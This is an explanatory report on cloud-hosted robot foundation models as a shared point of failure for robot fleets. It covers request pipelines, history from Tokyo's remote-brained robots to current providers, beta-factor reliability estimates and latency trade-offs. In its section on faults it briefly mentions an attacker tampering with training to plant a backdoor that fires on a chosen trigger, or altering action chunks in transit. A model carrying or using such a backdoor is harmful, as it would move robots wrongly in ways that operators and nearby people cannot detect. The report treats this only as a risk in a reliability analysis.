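# Cloud-served foundation models as a shared point of failure for robot fleets

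## How many robots come to depend on one hosted model

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can direct many kinds of robot through many kinds of task. Its developers train it on images, text and recordings of robots at work. Some robots run such a model on their own hardware. Others use a hosted model, which runs on remote servers. The robot sends its camera images over a network and carries out the movements or instructions that come back. An operator can connect a whole fleet to one hosted model, and an outage or a bad output can then affect every robot in the fleet.

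Such fleets are already in use. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that lets X Square Robot's robots share the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The company has hundreds of robots in production, some of which turn parcels over and push them onto conveyors. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a similar service for outside developers. Customers upload recordings of their task, start a training run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and connect their robots to the resulting model through the company's gateway. Most of the applications in the announcement, which included ones in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, ran on cloud servers.

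### What the models take in and put out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this type of model to RT-2, a language model that Google trained to generate robot actions directly and announced in July 2023.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. In each exchange, the model receives two or three colour images, a text command and the current angle of each joint, and returns a block of 50 future actions. Each action is a list of numbers that set joint positions, velocities or torques, depending on the robot. The model can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second, so at full speed a block covers one second of movement.

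That block is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that a model outputs in one answer. Robots often perform only part of it. In the example in *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions, the robot performs five, and a new chunk replaces the other five. Performing more of each chunk makes movement smoother and reduces the number of requests, but *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) notes that it also makes the robot slower to react to changes around it. If the hosted model stops answering, a robot without a model of its own has only the rest of its current chunk left to perform.

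A VLA's output for a given scene depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. Developers save new checkpoints as they train further, and two checkpoints with the same name and input format can make a robot move differently.

A planning model works a level higher, reasoning about a task and issuing steps or tool calls that another system turns into movement. Hansen and Xu (2026) describe Google's version in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It takes in streams of video, audio or text and calls functions that the developer has declared, including a VLA or a navigation program. In their demonstration, it directs Boston Dynamics' Spot robot to fetch a snack by calling Spot's own functions for navigation and arm movement.

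The two kinds often work together. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA design for serving a factory's robots, gives the example of packing a kit. The planning model inspects the workspace, decides that the screws go into the tray before the manual, and passes each step to the VLA as a sentence. It runs once for every several or several tens of VLA calls. A bad VLA output causes a bad movement, usually within a second or so, whereas a bad planning output is a wrong step that a VLA working correctly may carry out smoothly.

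### One request, from camera to motor

Published systems differ in detail, but a VLA request passes through roughly these steps.

1. The robot's own computer takes a frame from each camera and reads the joint angles. In openpi, the code that Physical Intelligence publishes for running its models, it shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels and packs the images, the joint readings and the written instruction into one message.
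2. The message crosses the network to an inference endpoint, the address and server to which robots send observations and from which they receive outputs. In ROSA a gateway takes in the message and routes it to a GPU with the right model.
3. The GPU runs the checkpoint that the operator has loaded. X Square's servers do this in three stages: they encode the images, process them together with the text, and then turn random noise into movements over ten refinement steps.
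4. The server sends back an action chunk, a grid of numbers with one row for each future moment and one column for each quantity that the robot controls.
5. The robot's computer adds the chunk to a local queue. Where new actions overlap with old ones, it replaces the old ones or blends the two, as in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025).
6. The motor controller, a small fast program on the robot, takes actions from the queue one by one and drives the motors accordingly.

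In the simplest version, the robot finishes a chunk before it sends the next image. The robot in *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a system for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), does this. It has no GPU, and a remote server with a 7-billion-parameter VLA returns eight actions at a time. The robot's computer checks each action before the robot moves. If one fails, the computer discards the rest of the chunk and requests another or halts.

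Other systems fetch the next chunk of actions while the robot is still moving. Hugging Face's client does this by sending a new observation once its action queue falls below a set level. With a small VLA, this roughly doubled the speed of task completion at a similar success rate. It also makes the robot's dependence on the model harder to notice, because the robot doesn't visibly wait as long as responses keep arriving. If they stop, the queue runs out. X Square's controller then pauses the robot until a usable chunk arrives.

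In openpi's example, the robot's code contains the server's address and port, and the message it sends holds images, joint readings and an instruction. Neither specifies a checkpoint. The operator chooses the checkpoint when starting the server, and can restart it with another without changing anything on the robot. This can be quick. Modal (2026), a cloud company whose GPUs Physical Intelligence uses for tests on its own robots, reports that checkpoints stored beside those GPUs load in under 30 seconds.

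### Sharing a server and sharing weights

Operators put more robots on each server to cut costs. In recordings from X Square's deployed robots, requests kept a dedicated copy of the model busy only 45–53% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues let robots share a copy, one consumer-grade GPU served 18 emulated robots on the company's own model, or 24 on π0.5, a successor to π0, with a median response under 150 milliseconds. The request streams were simulated, so these figures measure the server's capacity, not the work of physical robots. Jiang and colleagues add that remote computing saves the robot's battery and gives it access to far stronger chips. Developers also have a commercial reason to host their models, because weights placed on another firm's robots could be stolen, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* points out. LiveKit, which streams robot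 data, notes in its *Remote inference* documentation that operators can also update a hosted model without reinstalling software on the robots.

At 18 robots per GPU, a fleet of 1,000 needs about 56 GPUs. If one GPU fails and no spare takes over, 18 robots lose their model. If the gateway in front of the GPUs fails, all 1,000 robots lose it. If the operator loads a bad checkpoint on every GPU, all 1,000 receive bad movements while the service keeps running.

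That last case does not require a server. According to Modal, Physical Intelligence normally trains in the cloud and downloads the weights to a GPU attached to each of its own robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is a VLA for this kind of use, with weights that are stored and run on the robot. Such robots share the same weights without sharing a server.

| Arrangement | Shared between robots | Can the model go silent for all of them? | Can it give all of them wrong outputs? |
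|---|---|---|---|
| One service, one checkpoint | Server and weights | Yes | Yes |
| One service, a different checkpoint for each customer | Server | Yes | Yes, if an attacker controls the server; a flaw in one checkpoint stays with one customer unless the others inherited it too |
| A copy of one checkpoint on each robot | Weights | No, a failed computer stops one robot | Yes |

Physical Intelligence's service falls in the top row for robots that belong to the same customer and in the middle row for robots that belong to different customers. The ROSA design shares more than the VLA, because the planning model, a model that looks for unsafe situations and a model that checks progress all run on the same pool of GPUs. An outage of that pool would stop the remote checks as well as the VLA's movement commands. Jiang and colleagues leave emergency stopping and low-level control on the robot.

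Robots that run identical weights can fail at different times. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a study of software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) attribute joint failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that carries the cause to several components. In an outage, the coupling mechanism is the network connection, and the outage affects the robots within seconds. With a flaw in the weights, each robot has the flaw from the day it receives the checkpoint but fails only when it meets a scene that exposes it. Because robots face different scenes and π0 begins every answer from fresh random noise, these failures may be spread over weeks, unless something brings the triggering scene to many robots at once.

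### Three faults

A robot may send an observation and get no usable answer in time. The cause may be the network, the gateway, an overloaded GPU or the provider's decision to switch the service off. A very late answer counts as the same fault, since the robot may have left the position the answer was computed for. The robot can detect this fault without outside help because its queue empties.

An attacker can force a wrong answer by breaking into the server and altering the action chunks on their way out, or by tampering with training to leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger. The chunk still arrives on time and in the right format. Checks of the kind in *ChunkVLA-AM* can reject some bad actions, but a movement can pass every numerical check and still be wrong for the scene.

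A robot's behavior can change without any attack when the provider updates the model. A newer checkpoint, perhaps a better one on average, can produce a different movement in the same scene. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to update the underlying models rapidly as an advantage of its service, and for most customers on most days it probably is. However, the customer tested its robot, gripper and workplace with the old checkpoint.

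### Common-cause failure in numbers

Engineers call one fault that makes many machines fail together a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* adds two conditions, that the failures fall within a specified time and that they put the success of the system's mission in doubt. Nuclear engineers led the work on the subject, with a first guideline in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They were concerned that these failures can defeat redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A plant that needs one pump and has three is protected if one breaks, but not if a single cause stops all three. A fleet operator relies on similar redundancy when it assumes that most robots will be working while a few are in repair.

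If 1,000 robots each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault on any given day, and the faults are independent, the number of faulty robots per day follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1. On about 37% of days no robot fails, and on another 37% exactly one does. The probability that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one such day in some 25,000 years.

If the fault is fully shared, each robot still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing per day, and the average is still one faulty robot a day. But on average, 999 days out of 1,000 have no faults, and on the remaining day all 1,000 robots fail together. This happens about every 2.7 years. Faults per robot per year are the same for both fleets, so that figure alone doesn't show that a repair crew able to handle ten robots a day is ample when faults are independent and far too small when they are shared.

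Most fleets will lie somewhere between. The beta factor, β, is the share of a machine's faults that are common-cause. The method in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* splits each component's failure rate in two on this basis. If p is a robot's daily chance of a fault, then:

- chance per day of a shared fault that stops the whole fleet = βp
- chance per day that a given robot fails on its own = (1 − β)p

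With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the shared part is 0.0001 per day, which gives an average of one failure of the whole fleet every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The independent part produces an average of 0.9 faulty robots per day.

| β | Independent faults per day | Average wait for an all-fleet failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Practically infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 274 years |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 years |
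| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 years |

Twenty-seven years is the average wait for an all-fleet failure, but the chance of at least one in the first ten years is about 31%. The average wait is the same for 100 robots as for 100,000, since a larger fleet only raises the number of machines that stop.

The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for reliability engineers, it assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. It therefore can't represent a single failed GPU that stops 18 robots out of 1,000, or a staged update that reaches a tenth of the fleet. Other models, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to groups of different sizes. The standard version also ignores the chance of several independent failures at the same time, which is reasonable for two or three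 pumps but not for 1,000 robots, so the figures above include it. The figures also assume that all robots have the same p, that p and β stay constant, and that a fault counts once however long it lasts. In practice the risk is not constant, because it is highest just after a software update and because attackers choose when to attack.

The value 0.1 is an illustration, not a measurement of any robot fleet. β varies by type of fault, from close to 0 for a worn gripper to close to 1 for an outage of the only gateway. Moving a model from the robot to a server can change both the robot's fault rate and β. Suppose that professional hosting halves each robot's faults, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a day, but raises β from 0.01 to 0.5. The average robot then works better, but the expected wait for a day on which the entire fleet fails drops from 274 years to 11.

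## Remote robot brains from RoboEarth to today's model services

Roboticists began moving robots' computing onto other machines long before foundation models for robots existed. Each generation of these systems moved a different part of the work, so robots lost different functions when they disconnected.

### Tokyo's remote-brained robots

In *Remote-Brained Robots*, Inaba (1997) described an approach that his group at the University of Tokyo had developed during the 1990s, in which a robot's body and brain were separate machines linked by radio. Inaba could then connect a small robot to large parallel computers that it could not have carried, and try out AI techniques that researchers had previously run only in simulation. One of these robots had two arms and two legs and moved like an ape. According to *Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach*, its designers wanted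 to study behaviour that depends on sight. This needed a powerful vision system, which they kept on the laboratory computers.

Kagami, Inaba and Inoue (1997), in *Construction and Implementation of Software Platform in Remote-Brained Robot Approach*, divided the software into three parts. "Sensor&Actuator" processed sensor readings and controlled the motors, "Brain" held the programs for the robot's behaviour, and "Mother" held the tools for producing and improving those programs. They wanted one framework to serve different robot bodies, and today's model developers have the same goal.

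Even quick reactions depended on the remote brain. *Design and implementation of brain real-time part for remote-brained robot approach* covers a fast layer of that brain, applied to a humanoid's reactive movements. Without its radio link, such a robot had motors and sensors but very little to control the motors. That was tolerable for a laboratory robot with its researchers close by.

### Cloud robotics, RoboEarth and Rapyuta

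James Kuffner, a Carnegie Mellon professor then working at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. In the slides for his talk that year, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010), he cited the Tokyo robots as a precedent and proposed that a network of computers handle any processing that is heavy or needs a lot of data. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots With Their Heads in the Clouds* reported his argument that this would make robots "lighter, cheaper, and smarter", since a humanoid would no longer need a powerful computer and the large battery to run it. Kuffner also discussed robots that a person steers from a distance, with the human as the remote brain. He listed latency (the delay on the connection) and bandwidth as problems and noted that the method doesn't suit every task. Such robots were already fairly common, and the handbook chapter *Networked Robots* counts several hundred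 networked robots that developers had put online for the public by 2012.

*Cloud Robotics* (2020), by Rapyuta Robotics, a company that grew out of this research, splits Kuffner's idea into an "extended brain" and a "shared brain". The extended brain is computing power in a data centre, where the robot sends heavy calculations. The shared brain is a common store of knowledge about the world and about skills. A robot that loses its extended brain can't work out what to do next. If it loses only the shared brain, it can't look up anything new but keeps whatever it has already downloaded.

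RoboEarth, which the European Union funded from 2010 to 2014, was mostly a store of knowledge that robots could share. University groups in Eindhoven, Zurich, Munich, Stuttgart and Zaragoza built it with Philips. Its database held maps, models of objects and "action recipes", which broke a task into steps without tying them to one robot's hardware. To bring a drink to a patient, a robot would download the recipe, a map of the room and a model of the bottle, check that it had the abilities the recipe required, and turn the steps into movements with its own software. It could then upload what it had learned about the room for the next robot. In the final demonstration, in January 2014, four robots worked together in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven.

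A RoboEarth robot that went offline halfway through a task could, in principle, finish it if it already had the recipe. It would miss new tasks and other robots' corrections. A wrong entry for an object could still spread to every robot that downloaded it, but each robot's own sensors and control software determined how its motors moved.

Rapyuta, which researchers at ETH Zurich built as RoboEarth's cloud engine, let robots run their heavier programs remotely, each in its own computing environment on a server. Because these environments were in the same data centre, robots could exchange data quickly and work on a common map. In one experiment, small, cheap robots estimated their own movement on board and sent selected camera frames to the cloud, where Rapyuta merged them into one map and corrected it. A robot that lost the network could still track its movement for a while, but errors built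 up without the cloud's corrections.

### The risks in the 2015 survey

In the field's standard survey, published in 2015, Ben Kehoe, Sachin Patil, Pieter Abbeel and Ken Goldberg defined cloud robotics broadly, as any robot or automation system that relies on data or code from a network. The definition includes Kiva Systems' warehouse robots, which coordinated their routes by radio through a central server on the site. Some commercial fleets therefore already had one central computer, although it planned routes and didn't choose each movement of an arm.

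Kehoe and colleagues introduced the cloud with the example of an online word processor, whose users don't have to worry about maintenance or outages because someone else looks after the servers. The comparison is fair for office work, where a writer can wait out a rare failure, but a robot holding something heavy may not be able to wait.

The survey discusses risks that largely still apply today. Cameras on connected robots may capture private homes or trade secrets, and a hacker could take over a robot and use it to do damage. Connections vary in speed, so robot software must "degrade gracefully" when the cloud is slow or unavailable. The survey's example of how to do this is speech recognition on phones, where the phone sends the recording to the cloud, analyses it locally at the same time, and uses the best result available after a reasonable wait.

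That remedy requires a second, weaker program on the device that can do the same job. In 2015 this was fairly easy for many robot tasks, because the cloud supplied a map, a grasp or a route, and engineers had local methods for each. It's much harder when the remote part is a VLA that produces all of the arm's movements. The survey also mostly covers risks to one robot and its connection, and in its hacking example the attacker takes over a single robot.

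### CloudMinds

CloudMinds was the first company to build a large business on remote robot brains. Bill Huang, who had previously run China Mobile's research institute, founded it in 2015, with offices in California and China. Its cloud platform, HARIX, served many types of robot, including SoftBank's humanoid Pepper and machines for cleaning and patrolling. According to the company, the robots connected to HARIX over a private network that kept their traffic off the public internet. Human operators could take over when the software had no suitable response or action. In March 2020 CloudMinds supplied robots to a field hospital in Wuhan, where they took temperatures and delivered medicine.

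A private network protects against some attacks and some congestion, but it is also one more component that every robot shares. The human operators were a safeguard for when the AI had low confidence. They worked through the same platform, however, so a failure of the platform or the network would have cut the robots off from both the AI and the operators.

CloudMinds' largest troubles were commercial and regulatory, not technical. It applied to list its shares in New York in July 2019 but never completed the process. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department put three CloudMinds companies on its Entity List, along with other Chinese organisations that it considered a risk for military procurement. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. This didn't switch off any robots, but it restricted what the company could buy for the platform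 they all relied on.

The business carried on in China as Dataa Robotics, and by 2025 Chinese media were reporting unpaid wages and deserted offices. The company's stock market filing and the US trade notice both predate that decline, so neither shows what happened to robots that customers had already bought. When a provider closes, robots that depend on it lose service as they would in an outage, except that no one is working to restore it. A customer can ask a supplier about backup servers, but the whole fleet also depends on the supplier's finances and legal position.

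### Who sells hosted robot models now

Physical Intelligence opened the beta of its hosted service on October 13, 2026. Generalist, another robotics start-up, opened a waitlist for its models the same day, as Understanding Robots reports. Google's most capable Gemini Robotics models had been behind a similar waitlist for more than a year. Dream Labs offers a model that works on fixed two-armed robots without extra training, and offers further training for customers with other robots or higher demands. Other companies only run the servers. Y Combinator (2026) lists one of these, Dreamscale Labs, a four-person firm that hosts other companies' robot models in the cloud and claims 40–50% lower latency than existing specialist providers.

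TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese trade article on the launch, explains why this way of selling is new. Developers of robot models have often had to install their software privately for each customer, as separate projects, and argue each time about data rules and who is responsible if the result doesn't work. That is slow and expensive, but one customer's installation can fail without affecting the next. A single hosted service spares the developer most of that work, but it also removes the separation that keeps one failure from affecting other customers.

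More than a dozen companies appear in Physical Intelligence's announcement. One, Actor, used the company's models in a wheel loader with nobody in the cab, which scooped material into a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Another, Almond, had a two-armed robot removing rough edges from parts after four days with the service. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had trouble with their network connections. Its application form and Generalist's both ask whether a customer needs the model to run locally. Sunday Robotics, which makes a household humanoid, has moved its software from cloud servers onto the robot because unsteady home Wi-Fi was harming the robot's performance.

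Customers who don't want to depend on the service can run π0 themselves, because Physical Intelligence has published the model's weights and code for adapting it to other robots. A company that downloads them can keep one checkpoint for as long as it likes, and nobody else can switch it off. The company must supply its own GPUs and engineers, and π0 is older than the models on the hosted service.

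Accounts differ on how much of its own testing Physical Intelligence does in the cloud. Quan Vuong, one of its founders, discussed this in an April 2026 interview for Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026). The episode's published description confirms that the company runs its models in the cloud rather than on the device. *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), from the personal blog Creative Reason, quotes Vuong as saying the model sits in a data centre for "almost all of the robot evaluations we run at Pi today", including those of robots that make coffee, fold laundry and drive around. The blog also claims that no model code runs on the robot at all, which is hard to reconcile with the GPUs that Modal, two weeks earlier, described on the company's robots. Practice may have been changing quickly. Vuong was talking about tests on the company's own robots with staff nearby,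 so his remark doesn't establish how customers run theirs.

Creative Reason also gives a timing example in which each action chunk lasts 100 milliseconds and the robot requests the next one halfway through. If no answer comes, the robot has about 50 milliseconds of movement left. Inaba's ape also depended on a remote brain, but did not share it with other people's robots.

### Weave, Ultra and the missing numbers

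The best-documented commercial uses of Physical Intelligence's models are at two partner companies, Weave and Ultra, which reported their own results in a Physical Intelligence post (2026). Weave's robots fold laundry, including at a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in broad training, before adapting a model to one task, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. In one continuous recording of a full shift, a robot worked at 96.4% autonomy, and a remote team handled the rest.

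Both companies have an interest in reporting good numbers, and a single filmed shift may well have gone better than usual. Still, the figure gives some idea of how such a business might plan its staffing. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, its robot needed a person for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then in theory look after some 27 robots, provided that no two needed help at the same time. With a faulty model, all 27 would need help at once, and the remote team would be in the same position as the repair crew in the earlier calculation.

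Neither partner reports how many of its robots use Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra mentions a fleet "now scaling toward hundreds of deployments", which is a goal, not a count. The post also doesn't specify whether the models run in a data centre or beside the robots. The October announcement shows both companies' robots but says only that "most" of the early-access applications run in the cloud, without naming them. Outsiders can't tell from the published record whether an outage at Physical Intelligence's gateway would stop a packing robot in one of Ultra's warehouses.

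None of the companies that sell hosted robot models has published how many robots depend on its service, or how many of its customers would lose access to their model if one data centre failed. Modal mentions Physical Intelligence's "growing fleet" but doesn't give its size.

*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported in late October that the company was seeking at least $1 billion. Understanding Robots cites Leo Su, a robotics newsletter writer, as saying that the company doesn't yet charge its partners for access. The number of robots doing paid work through its gateway is therefore probably still small, perhaps in the hundreds at most. But this is a guess based on the company's finances, and a free service can control as many robots as a paid one.

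## Where the computation runs: data centre, site server or robot

An outage stops only the computation done away from the robot, so its effect on a fleet depends on where each part of the model runs. Four placements are common. In a fully hosted system, the whole VLA runs in a data centre. In a site-server system, it runs on a GPU in the customer's factory or warehouse. A split architecture runs a small, fast model on the robot and a large, slow one remotely. In an on-device system, the robot runs the whole model.

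| Placement | What crosses the network | How often | What chooses the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted | Images, joint readings and instruction go out, action chunks come back | About twice a second for π0, up to ten times in other designs | The VLA in the data centre |
| Site server | The same, over the site's own network | The same | The VLA on the site server |
| Split | Images go out, and a partial result or a written step comes back | From several times a second to once per step of the task | The small model on the robot, guided by the remote one |
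| On-device | Nothing while the robot works | Never | The VLA on the robot |

In every row, the robot's motor controller has no information about the task and normally follows whatever targets it receives. In practice, the component in the last column therefore controls the motors, unless a separate safety layer overrides it.

### Delay in a fully hosted system

The network is usually not the slow part of a hosted system. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) breaks down the delay for two of the company's robots, which used a model of about 3 billion parameters on a remote server over a wired connection.

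| Source of delay | Mobile robot | Static robot |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Shrinking the images | 11 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Other | 9.7 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 108 ms |

The network accounts for about 15% of the delay on the mobile robot and 6% on the static one. A larger model would increase the computing time in the first row, and a poor connection would increase the network delay in the second.

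Modal, which sells the cloud service Physical Intelligence used in its tests, reports a network overhead of only 10–15 ms. The two companies achieved this partly by keeping one connection open between each robot and its GPU, instead of making a new one for every request, and by using a protocol in which a lost packet doesn't delay the messages behind it. Physical Intelligence also chooses data centres near its robots. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 ms to every round trip. Modal's figure is for typical requests, but the slowest requests matter more to a moving robot.

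Moving the model onto the robot removes the network delay, but the robot still takes time to receive sensor data and start moving. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured these remaining delays in a robot system. An image was already about 50 ms old when the robot's computer received it from the camera, and the robot began to move about 15 ms after a command. Together, these two delays were slightly longer than the 62 ms the model took to run. Readings of the robot's joints were 26 ms out of date.

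The more often a robot needs an answer, the less delay it can tolerate. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, describes a two-armed robot that sends its camera images to a cloud GPU ten times a second. Each exchange therefore has to finish within 100 ms. The VLA uses 70–80 ms of that, which leaves 20–30 ms for the network and image handling. To save 5–15 ms, the survey recommends bypassing ROS, the software that many robots use to pass messages between their programs. A robot that executes longer action chunks needs answers less often, so it can tolerate much more delay.

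### How real-time chunking hides the delay

The simplest robots stop and wait for each chunk. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs on different hardware, shows what this costs. A robot arm performed 25 actions at 20 a second and then waited for the next 25. The average rate is roughly

actions per second = S / (L + S × Δt)

where S is the number of actions performed per request, L is the time from request to answer and Δt is the time between actions. With S = 25 and Δt = 0.05 seconds, the movements take 1.25 seconds. If the answer takes 0.11 seconds, the formula gives 18.4 actions a second, and if it takes 3.65 seconds, 5.1. The measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0, slightly lower because the formula ignores other overhead. Even a very slow server therefore left this arm working, at under a third of its speed.

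Physical Intelligence also ran its early models in this stop-and-wait way. The pauses slowed the robots down and put them in situations that weren't in the training recordings, because nobody had paused once a second while demonstrating a task.

Requesting the next chunk early removes the pauses, but the new chunk may not fit the movement in progress. A VLA could plan to pass a cup on the left in one chunk and on the right in the next, and a robot that switched between them halfway would jerk or hit the cup. Averaging the two plans doesn't help, because the average may go straight through the cup.

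Physical Intelligence's solution is real-time chunking. Its robots perform 50 actions a second, so with a delay of 139 ms, the first seven actions in a new chunk are out of date when it arrives. The method therefore sets those seven to the values from the old chunk, which the robot performs while it waits. The model then generates the rest to follow on smoothly, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph. Where later actions overlap with the old chunk, the method pulls them towards the old plan but still lets the model react to the new image. This works without retraining on existing VLAs that generate actions by refining random noise. In December 2025 the company added a version that it builds into training.

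Physical Intelligence tested the method by adding 100 ms and then 200 ms of artificial delay, which brought the mobile robot's total to 339 ms. It ran six tasks ten times each in every condition and measured how many steps of a task the robot completed per minute. This rate didn't change with real-time chunking, but it dropped substantially when the robot stopped and waited. Averaging didn't work at all with either added delay. The company was testing its own method, but the tasks were demanding, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable.

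The robot still reacts late, however. With a delay of 339 ms, the first 17 of the 50 actions in each chunk are already fixed, so the robot can't respond for a third of a second to anything that changes after it takes the picture. As the delay approaches one second, the old chunk runs out of actions to execute during the wait. Robots like these also keep up their output when slower provider servers raise the delay from 139 to 339 ms, so a fleet operator will notice the slowdown only by measuring response times directly.

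### A server on the same site

A site server receives the same images and returns the same action chunks as a data centre would, but the traffic stays in the building. The robots therefore keep working if the internet connection fails, and a server failure stops only the robots at that site.

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, with two large server GPUs that robots reach over the newest generation of Wi-Fi. The server GPUs were up to about three times faster, even with network delay included. On the Thor, π0 took 156 ms per request, a Xiaomi model 117 ms, and two smaller VLAs about 50 ms. π0 can therefore run on a robot, although the survey above describes a cloud GPU as necessary for models of this kind. On-board computing can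 also shorten a robot's operating time, by up to 45% in a Microsoft study that the paper cites.

The paper's main contribution is Robion, software that lets many robots share a server. The VLA's first stage, which processes the images and instruction, needs a lot of raw computing power. The second, which generates the movements, depends more on memory, and in π0 it used only 15% of the GPU's specialised arithmetic units. Robion therefore runs the first stage for some robots at the same time as the second stage for others. It also limits how much of the GPU the first stage can use, because that stage would otherwise occupy the whole chip and force the second to wait.

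Each model has its own queue for robots' requests. Robion takes up to two requests at a time from the queue whose oldest request is closest to its deadline. The default deadline is the time the Thor would have needed, so a robot loses no time by using the server if the answer arrives by then. One GPU met this deadline for at least 98% of requests while serving an average of 20 robots. The number of robots a GPU can serve depends heavily on how often they send requests. For π0, the limit was 27 robots at one request a second, 16 at two and 9 at four. An operator that wants its robots to react faster therefore needs more servers or smaller groups of robots.

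At the paper's prices, 20 Thor computers cost about $110,000, nearly seven times as much as one server GPU at about $16,000. This comparison leaves out the rest of the server and any spare GPU. With one spare, the Thor computers cost about three and a half times as much as the GPUs. In the largest test, a server with four GPUs handled 64 robots and eight models. If one GPU failed, the other three would have little room for its 16 robots, so an operator who wanted to keep them running would need to buy more capacity than these figures suggest.

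A 98% target also allows two late answers in every hundred. At two requests a second, each robot would get a late answer about every 25 seconds and need enough queued movement to cover the delay. Adamopoulos and colleagues simulated the robots' requests and took the network delays from earlier work, so a real factory with crowded Wi-Fi might do worse.

When the same software ran with the delays of a fast cloud connection and 24 robots per model, the share of requests that met their deadline was 18–24% lower than on the site server. This is weaker evidence for site servers than it seems, because the deadline for the two smallest models was only about 50 ms, and a robot with half a second of movement in its queue may not need an answer that quickly.

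### Dual-system robots need not use the cloud

Many humanoid robots have a dual-system design, in which a slow reasoning model guides a fast motor model. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the usual form, which pairs a planning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA). In other robots, the VLA itself is split into slow and fast parts.

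Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure announced in February 2025, is of the second type. Its slow half is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that updates seven to nine times a second. It summarises the scene and the instruction as a list of numbers and passes this to the fast half, a network of 80 million parameters that outputs movements 200 times a second. Both halves run on GPUs inside the robot. A later version, Helix 02, adds a third layer that runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact.

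NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoids from 2025, has a similar structure. Its slow half runs 10 times a second, a rate NVIDIA gave for a data-centre GPU, and its fast half produces 120 movements a second. Its successor, GR00T N1.5, took 53 ms on the Jetson Thor in tests by Adamopoulos and colleagues, so a robot can run both halves on its own computer.

These designs run at two speeds because a robot can take a tenth of a second to recognise a shelf but must react faster to keep its grip on a slipping box. The boundary between the two halves is therefore a convenient place for a network link, but developers don't have to put one there. An internet outage wouldn't stop a robot like Figure's from moving. If the slow half ran in a data centre instead, an outage would leave the fast half moving the robot using the last summary it received, which would soon be out of date.

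### Splitting one model across the network

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's first Gemini-based vision-language-action (VLA) model, describes a "backbone" in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot's own computer. The robot sends images and an instruction to the backbone over the network, and the decoder turns the backbone's output into action chunks. The developers trained the backbone, a smaller model, to imitate their reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, and optimised it for speed. This cut the response time from seconds to under 160 ms. The full path from camera image to action chunk takes about 250 ms. Because each chunk contains many actions, the robot still carries out 50 actions a second.

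The decoder determines the robot's final movements, but it can't replace the backbone because it has nothing new to decode without the backbone's output. This design let Google use a much larger model than a robot could carry. In tests on folding origami and packing a lunch box, the system did far better than two models that ran on a local workstation: a diffusion policy, which generates movements by refining random noise, and Google's own version of π0. The report attributes most of the gap to the stronger backbone.

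Several research groups have since worked on this kind of split, including where to cut the model. *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing time of every layer on both machines and chooses the cut with the shortest total. The best cut also depends on the connection. In one example, the model sends 102 kilobytes across the cut, which takes 10 ms on a good connection and 100 ms when the bandwidth falls to a tenth. Another cut sends a quarter as much data, which takes 25 ms on the poor connection. RoboECC predicts the bandwidth and moves the cut between layers that both machines have stored.

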